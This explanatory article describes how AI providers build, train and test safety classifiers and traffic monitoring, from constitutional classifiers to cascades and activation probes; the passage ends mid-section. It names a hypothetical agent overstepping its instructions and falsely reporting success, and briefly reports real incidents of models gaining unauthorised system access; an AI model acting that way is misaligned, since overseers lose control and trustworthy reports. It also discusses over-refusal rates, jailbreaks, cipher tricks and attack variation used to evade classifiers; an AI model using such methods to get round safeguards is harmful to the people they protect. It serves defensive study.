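# Provider-side classifiers and monitoring for AI models: how they are built and tested, and what they miss

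## Where a provider's safeguards sit in the path of a request

Providers, the companies that run large AI models and sell access to them, put their own safety checks around those models. Some checks run while the model answers. A classifier, which is a smaller model, scores the request and the answer for harm and can stop the exchange. Other checks later search stored traffic for misuse that shows only across many conversations. Because the provider runs all of these checks, a business that builds on the model gets them by default.

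Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but other providers monitor traffic too. In August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes it as a way to monitor for safety without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

### The parties and what each can see

A company that builds a product on a provider's model, such as a cooking app with an AI assistant, is the deployer, and the person typing into the app is the end user. The app combines the user's question with the earlier conversation and the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), then sends everything to the provider's API, the interface through which programs call the model. Many businesses buy the same access through a cloud reseller such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft.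 A deployer may also hire an outside vendor to filter or monitor the traffic, in addition to the provider's own safeguards.

The provider sees requests from all its customers and can compare them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes monitoring that goes beyond single prompts and individual accounts. But the provider usually knows little about the person making a request, because it sees only an account, often the deployer's, and some text. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that when US export controls required the company in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, it suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

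The deployer can know who its users are, what the app is for and what happened after the answer arrived, but only for its own product. The classifier gives it only a verdict. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request comes back marked as a refusal, often with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a sentence of explanation. The guide lists no field for a score, so a deployer cannot tell a borderline case from a flagrant one. The end user sees whatever the app displays. An outside vendor sees the traffic that the deployer routes to it, but not the model's inner workings.

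When a customer uses a model through a reseller, the reseller's platform carries the traffic and may hold the customer's logs, but the provider's classifiers still apply. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists real-time classifiers as consistent across such environments, and offline monitoring as present in all of them with some technical differences. Features can also reach resellers' platforms later. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the provider's automatic handover of a blocked request to another model did not work on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so developers there had to set up the handover in their own software.

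### How a classifier scores a request

The announcement of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first system of this kind, gives an example of the line a classifier must draw, which is to allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Suppose a user of the cooking app asks how to make a hotter mustard. The model reads the question as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, its internal layers compute long lists of numbers, called activations, which represent the text so far in the form the model works with. A classifier can score the text itself. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also scores the activations, which adds very little computation because the model has already produced them.

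The classifier produces a score, and the provider sets the threshold at which that score triggers an action. In an invented example, scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A question about making mustard hotter scores 0.01 and passes. A question about why mustard gas smelled of mustard in the First World War scores 0.6, and the classifier blocks it even though it is harmless, which is a false positive. A user who wants to make the gas asks in a roundabout way and scores 0.4, so the classifier misses the request. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch that request but still block the history question, while raising it to 0.7 would allow the history question but still miss the request. No threshold gets both right because the harmless question scores higher than the harmful one, so fixing both mistakes requires a better classifier. Until it has one, a provider has to choose which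 mistake it prefers. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one answer or one kind of behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a domain. Some tests have used a stricter definition. In the bug bounty for the first system, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

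Providers worry most about the universal kind because of how they expect serious harm to happen. Anthropic's consultations with biosecurity experts suggested that a model would contribute to a weapon mainly by helping with long processes that need repeated exchanges and can fail at many points. Someone attempting that needs a method that keeps working from one question to the next. So Anthropic did not design its protections to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as a chemical formula, though the protections often block those too.

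### From the app to the model and back

The provider can act before it has any text to read. Anthropic has defences against fraudulent account creation, and the account also affects which classifiers apply. In 2025 Anthropic set up a procedure for exempting organisations with legitimate work in a restricted field from certain classifier actions. It checks that each organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. It continues to monitor exempt customers and reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on. This sorting of customers now shapes the product range. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

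When the cooking app's request arrives, classifiers check the prompt. Anthropic can run several at once, each checking for a particular kind of harm. Instead of blocking a request that a classifier flags as a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer away from harm. The model then receives some instructions that the deployer did not write.

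A request that gets through the input check reaches the model, which may still decline because its developer trained it to refuse certain things. This training is weak protection against a determined attacker. Anthropic automatically generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% figure doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. Still, the size of the drop explains why a provider would add classifiers to a model already trained to refuse. Deployers can easily confuse the model's own refusals with classifier blocks. Bricken and colleagues point out that both return the same stop reason, and that the category, if there is one, identifies the classifier.

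Classifiers continue checking an answer while the model writes it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that, since the Claude 4 models, classifiers have been able to end a streamed answer partway. The newer classifier designed by Cunningham and colleagues scores tokens in batches as the model produces them, and reads each batch together with the request because an answer can look harmless on its own. When a classifier stops an answer midway, part of it may already be on the user's screen. Anthropic tells deployers to treat that fragment as incomplete and discard it.

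What happens to a flagged request depends on where it came from. Anthropic describes how this works for Fable 5 in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request automatically goes to a less capable model, called a fallback, and a notice tells the user which one. The API blocks flagged requests by default, and a deployer that wants a fallback must opt in to one or write its own. The API returns the block as a normal response rather than an error, so an app that checks only for errors may show its user an empty reply. Resending the request to the same model does not help, because the text that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and sent the flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it later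 began routing flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

Slower checks, known as offline monitoring, can run after the answer has been sent, if the provider has kept data to examine. Retention terms vary by contract. Anthropic required 30 days' storage of all Fable 5 traffic at launch, whereas under some zero-data-retention agreements it normally keeps the classifier results but not the prompts and answers. Anthropic says offline monitoring performs better than live checks because it isn't subject to their limits on time and computing power, though it cannot step in right away. Offline monitoring can also connect exchanges that look ordinary individually. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of account-level trouble, such as an automated influence operation.

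A person may then review what the automated systems flagged, and that person need not work for the provider. Under a scheme Anthropic announced in September 2026, flags go directly to the customer's own staff, and the activity data can stay in the customer's cloud account. Many firms in regulated industries had asked for this, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. If an investigation finds a pattern of violations, Anthropic can warn the account holder or, in severe cases, close the account. The cooking app's account belongs to the deployer, so one abusive user, or a thief with the company's stolen credentials, could endanger the service for all the app's other users.

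### From one kind of weapon to whole fields

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025) described the first constitutional classifiers, named after the constitution, a written set of rules on permitted and restricted content from which developers generate the training data. In May 2025 Anthropic put such classifiers on Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter standard for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the standard but applied it as a precaution, and the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. A second generation, which needed much less compute to run, followed in January 2026. For Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, Anthropic widened the coverage to offensive cybersecurity, most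 requests about biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting the model's abilities to train a competitor).

### Misuse by people and misconduct by the model

Everything in that list is something a person might try to do with the model. A model can also cause harm by acting against its instructions, and this matters more once it works as an agent, taking actions through software as well as writing answers. Suppose the cooking app's assistant can order groceries. A user who coaxes it into explaining how to make a poison is misusing the model. But if a user asks for flour, and the assistant cancels the rest of the week's order to stay within budget and then reports that all is well, the harm comes from the model's own actions. A classifier that looks for dangerous topics would miss this, because the conversation is only about groceries.

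Anthropic's September announcement mentions "both misuse and autonomous misbehavior". The system card for Fable 5 separately assesses the risk that people use the model to make weapons and the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. There have been real cases. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

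Anthropic built most of these classifiers against misuse. It gave that purpose for the standard it applied to Opus 4, and gives it again for the safeguards on Fable 5.2. The categories Anthropic returns when it blocks a request also suggest this purpose. They are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a catch-all for other parts of the usage policy. The four named categories concern what a request asks for or could enable, and none covers a model that has exceeded its instructions.

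Safeguards against misuse by users may also catch some misbehavior by an AI agent itself. A classifier that scores the model's output might stop an agent that started writing malware, whether or not a user had asked for it. Offline monitoring could in principle detect an agent's odd conduct over many sessions, although the signals that Anthropic names for its enterprise scheme are attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Both checks would probably miss an assistant that cancels the wrong groceries using ordinary commands.

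## Writing the rules and training the classifiers

Before training a classifier, a provider has to decide what the classifier should block. Clearly harmful requests, such as those for working ransomware, are easy to decide on because hardly anyone has a good reason to make them. Most of the effort goes into requests that an attacker and a defender would word the same way, which are common in cybersecurity.

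### Fable 5's cybersecurity rules

After redeploying Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published the rules behind the model's cybersecurity classifiers. The rules sort requests into four categories, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly harmless, and list what the classifiers ignore. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

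| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing or debugging malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data off its owner's machines | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, gaining extra privileges inside a network, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
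| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it, teaching | Allow |
| Out of scope | Scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, web scraping, captcha solving, theft from cryptocurrency wallets | Leave to other classifiers, or treat as harmless |

The items on the prohibited list generally help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but it bans them anyway because they do so much damage and appear so often in real attacks.

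High-risk dual use is harder, because a professional tester and a criminal go through the same steps. They differ in who they are and who authorised the work, but a classifier cannot determine either from the text, since anyone can claim to have permission. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. It expects to allow many requests in the low-risk category, but deliberately blocks a large share as a safety margin.

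Software vulnerabilities show why the rules follow use and not topic. Anthropic sorts requests about them by what the answer would enable. Repairing a known flaw is benign. Finding a flaw that other available models could also find is low-risk, on the long-standing view among security researchers that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly. Finding a flaw that only top experts could spot is high-risk, and so is turning any flaw into a working exploit. A rule that blocked the whole topic would be easy to write, but it would stop a programmer from fixing a flaw that someone had already reported, or a student from asking how a famous one worked, and Anthropic counts both requests as benign. Leaving the topic out of the rules would let an attacker ask for unknown flaws in widely used software.

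Requests about malware divide in a similar way, even when most of their text is identical. Pasting in a malicious program and asking what it does, as an analyst might, is benign, but asking for the same program's bugs to be fixed is prohibited.

The rule on vulnerabilities depends on what other models can do, which does not appear in the request and changes every few months. Several models may later be able to find a flaw that only Fable 5 could find at its launch, and the rule would then put that flaw in a different category. So training examples for that boundary go out of date even if nobody edits the rules.

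OpenAI's automated monitoring flags biology-related conversations and then analyses them, according to *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. NTI says OpenAI immediately blocks direct requests for help with bioweapons, usually gives only general answers where information could be dangerous but also has scientific uses, and lets basic explanations through. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* adds that a block also triggers automated review, and human review if needed. A topic filter can be crude if a match leads only to a closer look, but false matches do much more harm if they lead straight to a block, as they could with Fable 5's broad biology classifiers at launch.

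### The usage policy is much wider than the block list

The classifiers enforce only a small part of what Anthropic forbids. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its models, including the end users of other companies' products. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Its bans include election disinformation, fake reviews, pyramid schemes, predictive policing, plagiarism, erotic chat and sustained, needless cruelty towards the models. Anthropic also attaches conditions to uses it permits. For example, a company that screens job applicants with Claude must have a qualified person review each recommendation and tell applicants that AI played a part.

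Much of this is invisible in a conversation. A classifier cannot check whether the qualified reviewer exists. It cannot reliably catch plagiarism either, because a student who plans to hand in an essay as her own and a manager who wants a first draft may send the same prompt. Anthropic describes its real-time safeguards as covering "select domains". Elsewhere, it relies on its Safeguards team to detect and monitor violations, and then acts against the account. When it detects child sexual abuse material, it reports its findings to the authorities.

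The classifiers also block some activity that the policy allows. Anthropic permits security testing on systems that the user owns or has authority to test, but Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block penetration testing even when the system's owner has agreed to it. Customers can apply for adjusted safeguards through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic states in the policy that a block is not in itself a sign of a violation. A deployer that relies on its log of blocked requests to identify rule-breakers will therefore accuse some innocent users and miss most kinds of violation.

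### Turning rules into training examples

A classifier learns from many examples of both allowed and prohibited content. Collecting them from real users would be slow and would have to be repeated whenever the rules changed. Sharma and colleagues instead had language models write the examples, using the rules as instructions. Cunningham and colleagues have since published a successor that supersedes the 2025 system's results, but the original method is still worth studying closely because other developers have copied it.

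The process starts with the constitution, and the published example concerns chemical weapons. The harmful content it defines covers acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as evading controls on buying dangerous chemicals.

The harmless side is much longer. It includes school chemistry and the chemistry of baking, but also building a bomb, running a phishing scam and counterfeiting money. Those count as harmless here because this classifier is meant to recognise only chemical weapons, and other safeguards have to deal with the rest. Other entries use words from the harmful list in innocent contexts, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing "release systems" for a computer program. These examples keep the classifier from relying on single words such as "purify".

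Next, a model writes requests that span all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to decline harmful requests, because an ordinary model would refuse to write half of the examples. It still refused sometimes, so another model filtered out the refusals, which would otherwise have been mislabeled in the training data.

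The team then created more examples by translating the existing ones into other languages, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompts around them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. This varies the form of each example but keeps its meaning, so the classifier is less likely to learn to associate harm only with plain English. More kinds of variation, more data, and larger classifiers generally improved robustness.

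More data did not always help. The team also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The prototype's classifiers learned from these attacks, but the improved classifiers did not, because the supposedly harmless examples from this process were too similar to the harmful categories and blurred the boundary between harmless and harmful.

Harmless examples also came from a pool of ordinary requests and answers, which Anthropic got from outside contractors rather than from its users' conversations. To test whether the pool was enough on its own, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on it without the synthetic examples from the harmless constitution. Adding those examples back improved robustness by over 40%.

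Harmless examples help to catch harmful requests, probably because they allow a lower threshold. If the classifier gives innocent chemistry questions low scores, the provider can lower the threshold and catch more attacks. In early experiments the team also cut false positives by looking at what one version blocked wrongly, adding those subjects to the harmless constitution and training again.

### Two classifiers, one for each direction

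The 2025 system used separate classifiers for the request and the answer. Both started as copies of a language model (Claude 3.5 Haiku in the improved version), taken before its safety training. This gave better results than starting from the safety-trained model. A safety-trained model has already been trained to treat some content as harmful, so it may treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous even when the constitution restricts only chemical weapons.

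The input classifier keeps the form of an ordinary language model. It receives the conversation in a template that explains the task and ends with an unfinished sentence, which the model completes with "harmful" or "not harmful". Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block any attempt to set up a code or cipher, whatever the hidden content, because the output classifier receives only the answer and may be unable to interpret one written in code.

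The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing. In place of a verdict in words, it has a small extra layer that produces a score between 0 and 1 after every token. The score is a prediction about the whole answer, including the part that the model has not written yet. To train it, the team took complete answers with known labels and penalised the classifier at every position where its estimate strayed from the final label. If *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₜ is the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens, the quantity that training minimises is

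λ · L(text) + Σₜ CE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the true label. L(text) is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly. It keeps the model from losing too much of its original language ability, and λ sets its weight. Because the model is trained to predict the final label at every position, an opening that usually leads to harmful content should score high before the harmful details appear.

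Live use creates a further complication, because a single high score ends the answer for good. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores run 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3. The answer stops at the third token, and the later fall to 0.3 never matters. To match this, the team wanted the classifier to train on the highest score so far and not on the current one. Training that way from the start can be unstable, since only the position with the highest score receives any correction. So they blended the two. With *s*ₜ for the score at token *t*,

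*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) · *s*ₜ + ω · max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

ω started at 0, so only the current score was used, and rose steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

In direct comparisons, classifiers with the extra scoring layer were somewhat less accurate than classifiers that completed a sentence, for both requests and answers. The team kept the scoring layer for answers because it made streaming simpler.

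An output classifier needs to stop a harmful answer before the user has seen the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues tested this using the answers to about 10,000 attacks. They took each answer that only the output classifier had blocked, cut it off where the classifier would have stopped it, and checked whether the text a user would already have seen was harmful. It was harmful in 117 cases, a little over 1% of the attacks.

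### What the 2025 system achieved in automated tests

For the main test, the two Haiku classifiers guarded a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks sought answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical weapons and combined published jailbreaks, new ones from Anthropic's own testers, ciphers, translations and rewordings. Sharma and colleagues report results for attacks whose techniques were absent from the classifiers' training data. An attack succeeded if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including at least two distinct harmful ones. This test produced the drop from 86% to 4.4% described earlier. No single technique drew answers to all ten questions.

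The team also tried prompting the larger Sonnet model to act as the classifier, without further training. Even with 32 worked examples in the prompt, it stopped fewer attacks, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run than the trained classifiers.

The trained classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's own Claude.ai app, an increase that Anthropic said in its announcement was not statistically significant in a sample of that size. Few of those conversations can have been about chemistry, where the classifiers blocked more. Among 1,000 chemistry-related conversations with real users, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of a set of harmless but very hard graduate-level chemistry questions, against 1.5% of an easier set, so people doing advanced chemistry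 were the most likely to be wrongly blocked. Sharma and colleagues attributed these mistakes to the classifiers' limited understanding of the subject, and larger classifiers did make fewer of them at the same level of robustness.

The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's prices and the length of typical exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Nearly all of the extra cost therefore came from a smaller model reading the same long prompt again.

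Software ran and graded all of these tests. The people Anthropic paid to attack the system worked on an earlier, much stricter prototype, so their results don't necessarily apply to the cheaper version.

### How exact the rules need to be

Making examples from a constitution works only if the rules settle the cases that come up. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco AI Defense, Cisco's AI security business, tested how much detail the rules need to produce consistent labels for training and testing classifiers. Published systems often define a category such as harassment in a sentence or two, and whoever applies the definition fills the gaps with their own sense of the word.

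Berlin and Swanda wrote a long document for each category. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. A conversation counts as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, so a bomb threat aimed at nobody in particular does not count. The document also includes rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. Each conversation gets separate labels for what the user is trying to do and for what appears in the text, so a refused request for a defamatory message is labelled as harmful intent without harmful content.

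In the first experiment, people and language models applied the same documents to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The table shows the number of conversations per 1,000 on which three raters did not all agree about the user's intent.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

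The gap is widest for non-violent crime, which ranges from piracy to drug manufacture. The document explicitly lists piracy, yet three of the four people who labelled the set did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free. People also tended to put a conversation in only one category when it belonged in several.

The second experiment had six models apply both a one-paragraph definition and the full document to WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Agreement improved most on harassment, where GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about intent in 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 0.4 with the full document. Agreement improved much less on hate speech, probably because a sentence or two already defines the category fairly well, and some of those differences fall within the margin of error.

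The long documents worked less well for a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano. It disagreed with Opus far more often than the larger models did, and in 93% of those disagreements it flagged something that Opus had passed. It tended to react to harmful words without applying the exceptions that followed in the rules. Live classifiers have to be small and cheap, so this result favours the approach of Sharma and colleagues, in which a large model applies the rules in advance and the small one learns from the resulting examples.

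The evidence that the labels are accurate is weaker than the evidence that they are consistent. With the first version of the harassment document, the labels missed 65% of the HarmBench conversations that people had marked as harassment. Most of those misses were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. The document excluded political criticism, so the model followed a clear rule to a result that the human raters rejected. After several rounds of small corrections, the labels still missed 48%. Berlin and Swanda treat the human labels as correct here, although they argue elsewhere in the paper that people apply the rules less faithfully than models do. Their results establish that detailed rules make labels repeatable, but someone still has to decide whether the rules themselves are right.

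Even with the longest document, the strongest models still differed on 191 labels, and most of those that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand were ambiguous. The models cited different passages of the same rules, and the choice between those passages depended on how suspicious to be of the user. Fable 5's high-risk category has the same problem, and longer rules will not solve it when the answer depends on who the user is.

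### An open classifier built from a constitution

Anthropic has not released its classifiers, so outsiders cannot inspect them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an attempt to build similar classifiers. Anyone can download the two models, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. They check only the request, so they cannot catch a harmless-looking prompt that leads to a harmful answer.

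The constitution covers far more than the chemical-weapons example of Sharma and colleagues. It consists of 46 files, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on everyday ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated matching harmless requests that keep the subject and much of the vocabulary but change the purpose. A request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how fire investigators detect accelerants. Both contain the same alarming words, so the classifier has to tell them apart by purpose. Of roughly 1.26 million training examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are everyday requests.

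At first, the developers translated only the harmful examples into other languages, and the classifier learned to associate foreign scripts with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. The released version has both harmful and harmless examples in all 46 added languages. For the same reason, it also includes harmless requests written in jailbreak styles, such as role-play and code blocks.

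On seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model reached an average F1 score of 90.9. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. The best competing open classifier, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged 87.0. The smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger version averaged about 92 and missed 7.7% of harmful requests, but the report gives two false-positive rates for it, 3.5% in the summary and 4.7% in the results. It is therefore unclear whether the larger version wrongly flags harmless requests more or less often than the smaller one.

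These rates aren't comparable to the 0.38 points from Claude.ai, because benchmarks contain far more borderline and harmful requests than ordinary traffic and the rules differ. HaloGuard may also have had an advantage on the tests, because its developers modelled the style of their synthetic requests partly on the training portions of datasets behind four of the seven benchmarks, though they excluded the test portions. Its lead over the other classifiers was large on two of those four and small on a third, and it trailed several of them on the fourth.

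The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's apparent errors and concluded that most of the supposed misses were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. They judged this by their own constitution, which favours a classifier trained on it. Their conclusion has some independent support, because Berlin and Swanda found that the makers of HarmBench, one of the seven benchmarks, never published working criteria for its categories. A HarmBench score therefore partly measures how closely a classifier's written rules match unstated criteria.

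## Checking live traffic at low cost

People expect an answer to start appearing almost at once, so a provider can't hold the text back until a classifier has checked all of it. The classifier has to check the text every few tokens as the model produces it, and the provider pays for those checks on all its traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. Even a small error rate affects many exchanges. A provider that handled ten million exchanges a day and wrongly blocked 0.1% of them would interrupt ten thousand daily.

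Anthropic's 2025 system could check an answer as it streamed, but it raised the cost of running the model by almost a quarter. It also checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that shows only when the two are checked together. Cunningham and colleagues changed the design one part at a time, first to catch such harm and then to reduce the cost.

### One check for the request and the answer

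The exchange classifier first scores the request by itself, then keeps scoring the request and answer together as the answer grows. A naive implementation would reprocess the whole conversation for every new batch of tokens. Prompt caching avoids most of that work by reusing the classifier's intermediate results for text it has already processed.

For the exchange classifier, the team used an input classifier made from Claude 3.5 Haiku by the 2025 recipe, with rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It already worked well on whole exchanges. For comparison, they built a version of the older system, with a Haiku classifier on requests and a smaller model on answers. They set the thresholds so that each system blocked 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Per attempt, paid attackers found serious bypasses of the exchange classifier about half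 as often as of the comparison system. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a Haiku-sized model now had to process the answers too.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Most traffic doesn't need a check of that size. A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costly check only on the exchanges that the cheap one flags. Take the cost of running the costly check on all traffic as 1. If the cheap check costs *c* on that scale and flags a share *e* of the traffic, then

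total cost = *c* + *e*

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small internal model checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small model is about a third the size of the Haiku classifier, so the cascade uses less than half the compute needed to run the Haiku classifier on everything (0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43).

Users don't see when an exchange is escalated, so a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra compute. The team therefore set the threshold of the lightweight first check low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data. The low threshold was necessary because a harmful exchange that the first check misses never reaches the second, more accurate classifier. If the first check flags 98% of attacks and the second recognises 95% of those, the two together stop about 93%.

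Compared with the exchange classifier from the first step, the cascade cut the cost of the safeguards by a factor of 5.4. Not all of that came from the two-stage design. Replacing the old classifier with the Haiku 4.5 one, which ran on better-optimised software, would have cut the cost by a factor of three without any cascade. (Three times the saving of 1/0.43 would be about seven, more than the reported 5.4, so these rounded figures only roughly fit together.)

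The cheap check accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 total cost, or 77%, because it runs on all traffic. Halving its price would save about 0.17, compared with 0.05 from halving the share of traffic escalated. This cascade costs at least 0.33 however little traffic it escalates, so to go lower, the provider needs a first check that costs almost nothing.

### A probe on the model's activations

The guarded model has already computed a long list of activations for each token. A linear probe takes those numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Write *ψ*ₜ for the activations at token *t*, with the numbers from all the model's layers joined into one list. The probe's raw score and its estimate that the exchange is harmful are

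*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ)

*W* holds one weight for each activation, and *b* is a single constant. Training sets both without changing the guarded model. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −3 becomes 0.05.

For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each of 188,416 numbers, or about 377,000 operations per token. A small external model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The linear probe is also fast. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that much larger probes, with 12.6 million parameters, ran in under a millisecond on an 8-billion-parameter model, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. Those probes also needed no separate hardware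 or network calls.

A score for every token is noisy, and a single high one could end a harmless answer. So during training Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over the last 16 tokens:

*a*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which still counts as harmless. It takes a run of suspicious tokens to raise the average enough to change that. In tests of different window lengths, performance was best at around 16 tokens and got worse with shorter or longer windows.

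Labels are harder to deal with. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two answers that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other does not. If training penalised every token equally, the identical openings would pull the probe towards "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other, and it would settle on 0.5 for a paragraph with nothing wrong in it. The loss therefore gives each position a weight:

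*w*ₜ = exp(*a*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*a*ₛ/τ)

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ · CE(*y*, σ(*a*ₜ))

CE is the same cross-entropy penalty as in the 2025 system, and *y* is again 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The weights add up to 1 and are calculated with the softmax formula, which gives the highest scores the most weight. The constant τ sets how strongly the weighting is tilted towards those scores, and the team used τ = 1.

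Suppose an exchange has three positions with averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2. Their weights are 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987, so the last position dominates. If the exchange is harmful, the penalty is 0.17, compared with 2.1 under equal weighting, because the probe is barely penalized for scoring the first two positions as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the penalty is 2.1 instead of 0.74, because the one confident mistake gets nearly all the weight. This matches live use, where a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

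Unlike the 2025 output classifier, the probe doesn't have to predict the final label from the opening, so its score can stay low until the harm begins. The new loss also worked better than the 2025 training method when the two were compared directly on probes. Dropping either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse, and dropping both hurt it most.

In deployment, a moving average takes the place of the 16-token window. After each token, the system updates one stored number:

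new average = α · *z*ₜ + (1 − α) · old average

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. Older tokens fade out gradually instead of dropping off after 16 steps. The reason is convenience, since the server needs to keep a single number for each conversation and not the last 16 scores.

The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to obtain weapons information. None of these people's attempts had been used in training. With every classifier set to block 0.1% of WildChat, the probe missed fewer attacks than the lightweight external model from the cascade and nearly matched the Haiku 4.5 classifier. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all of the model's layers, and more succeeded when it used fewer. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is a good reason not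 to let a probe block anything by itself.

### Different mistakes

The final system uses the probe as the cheap check in a cascade. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier made from Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

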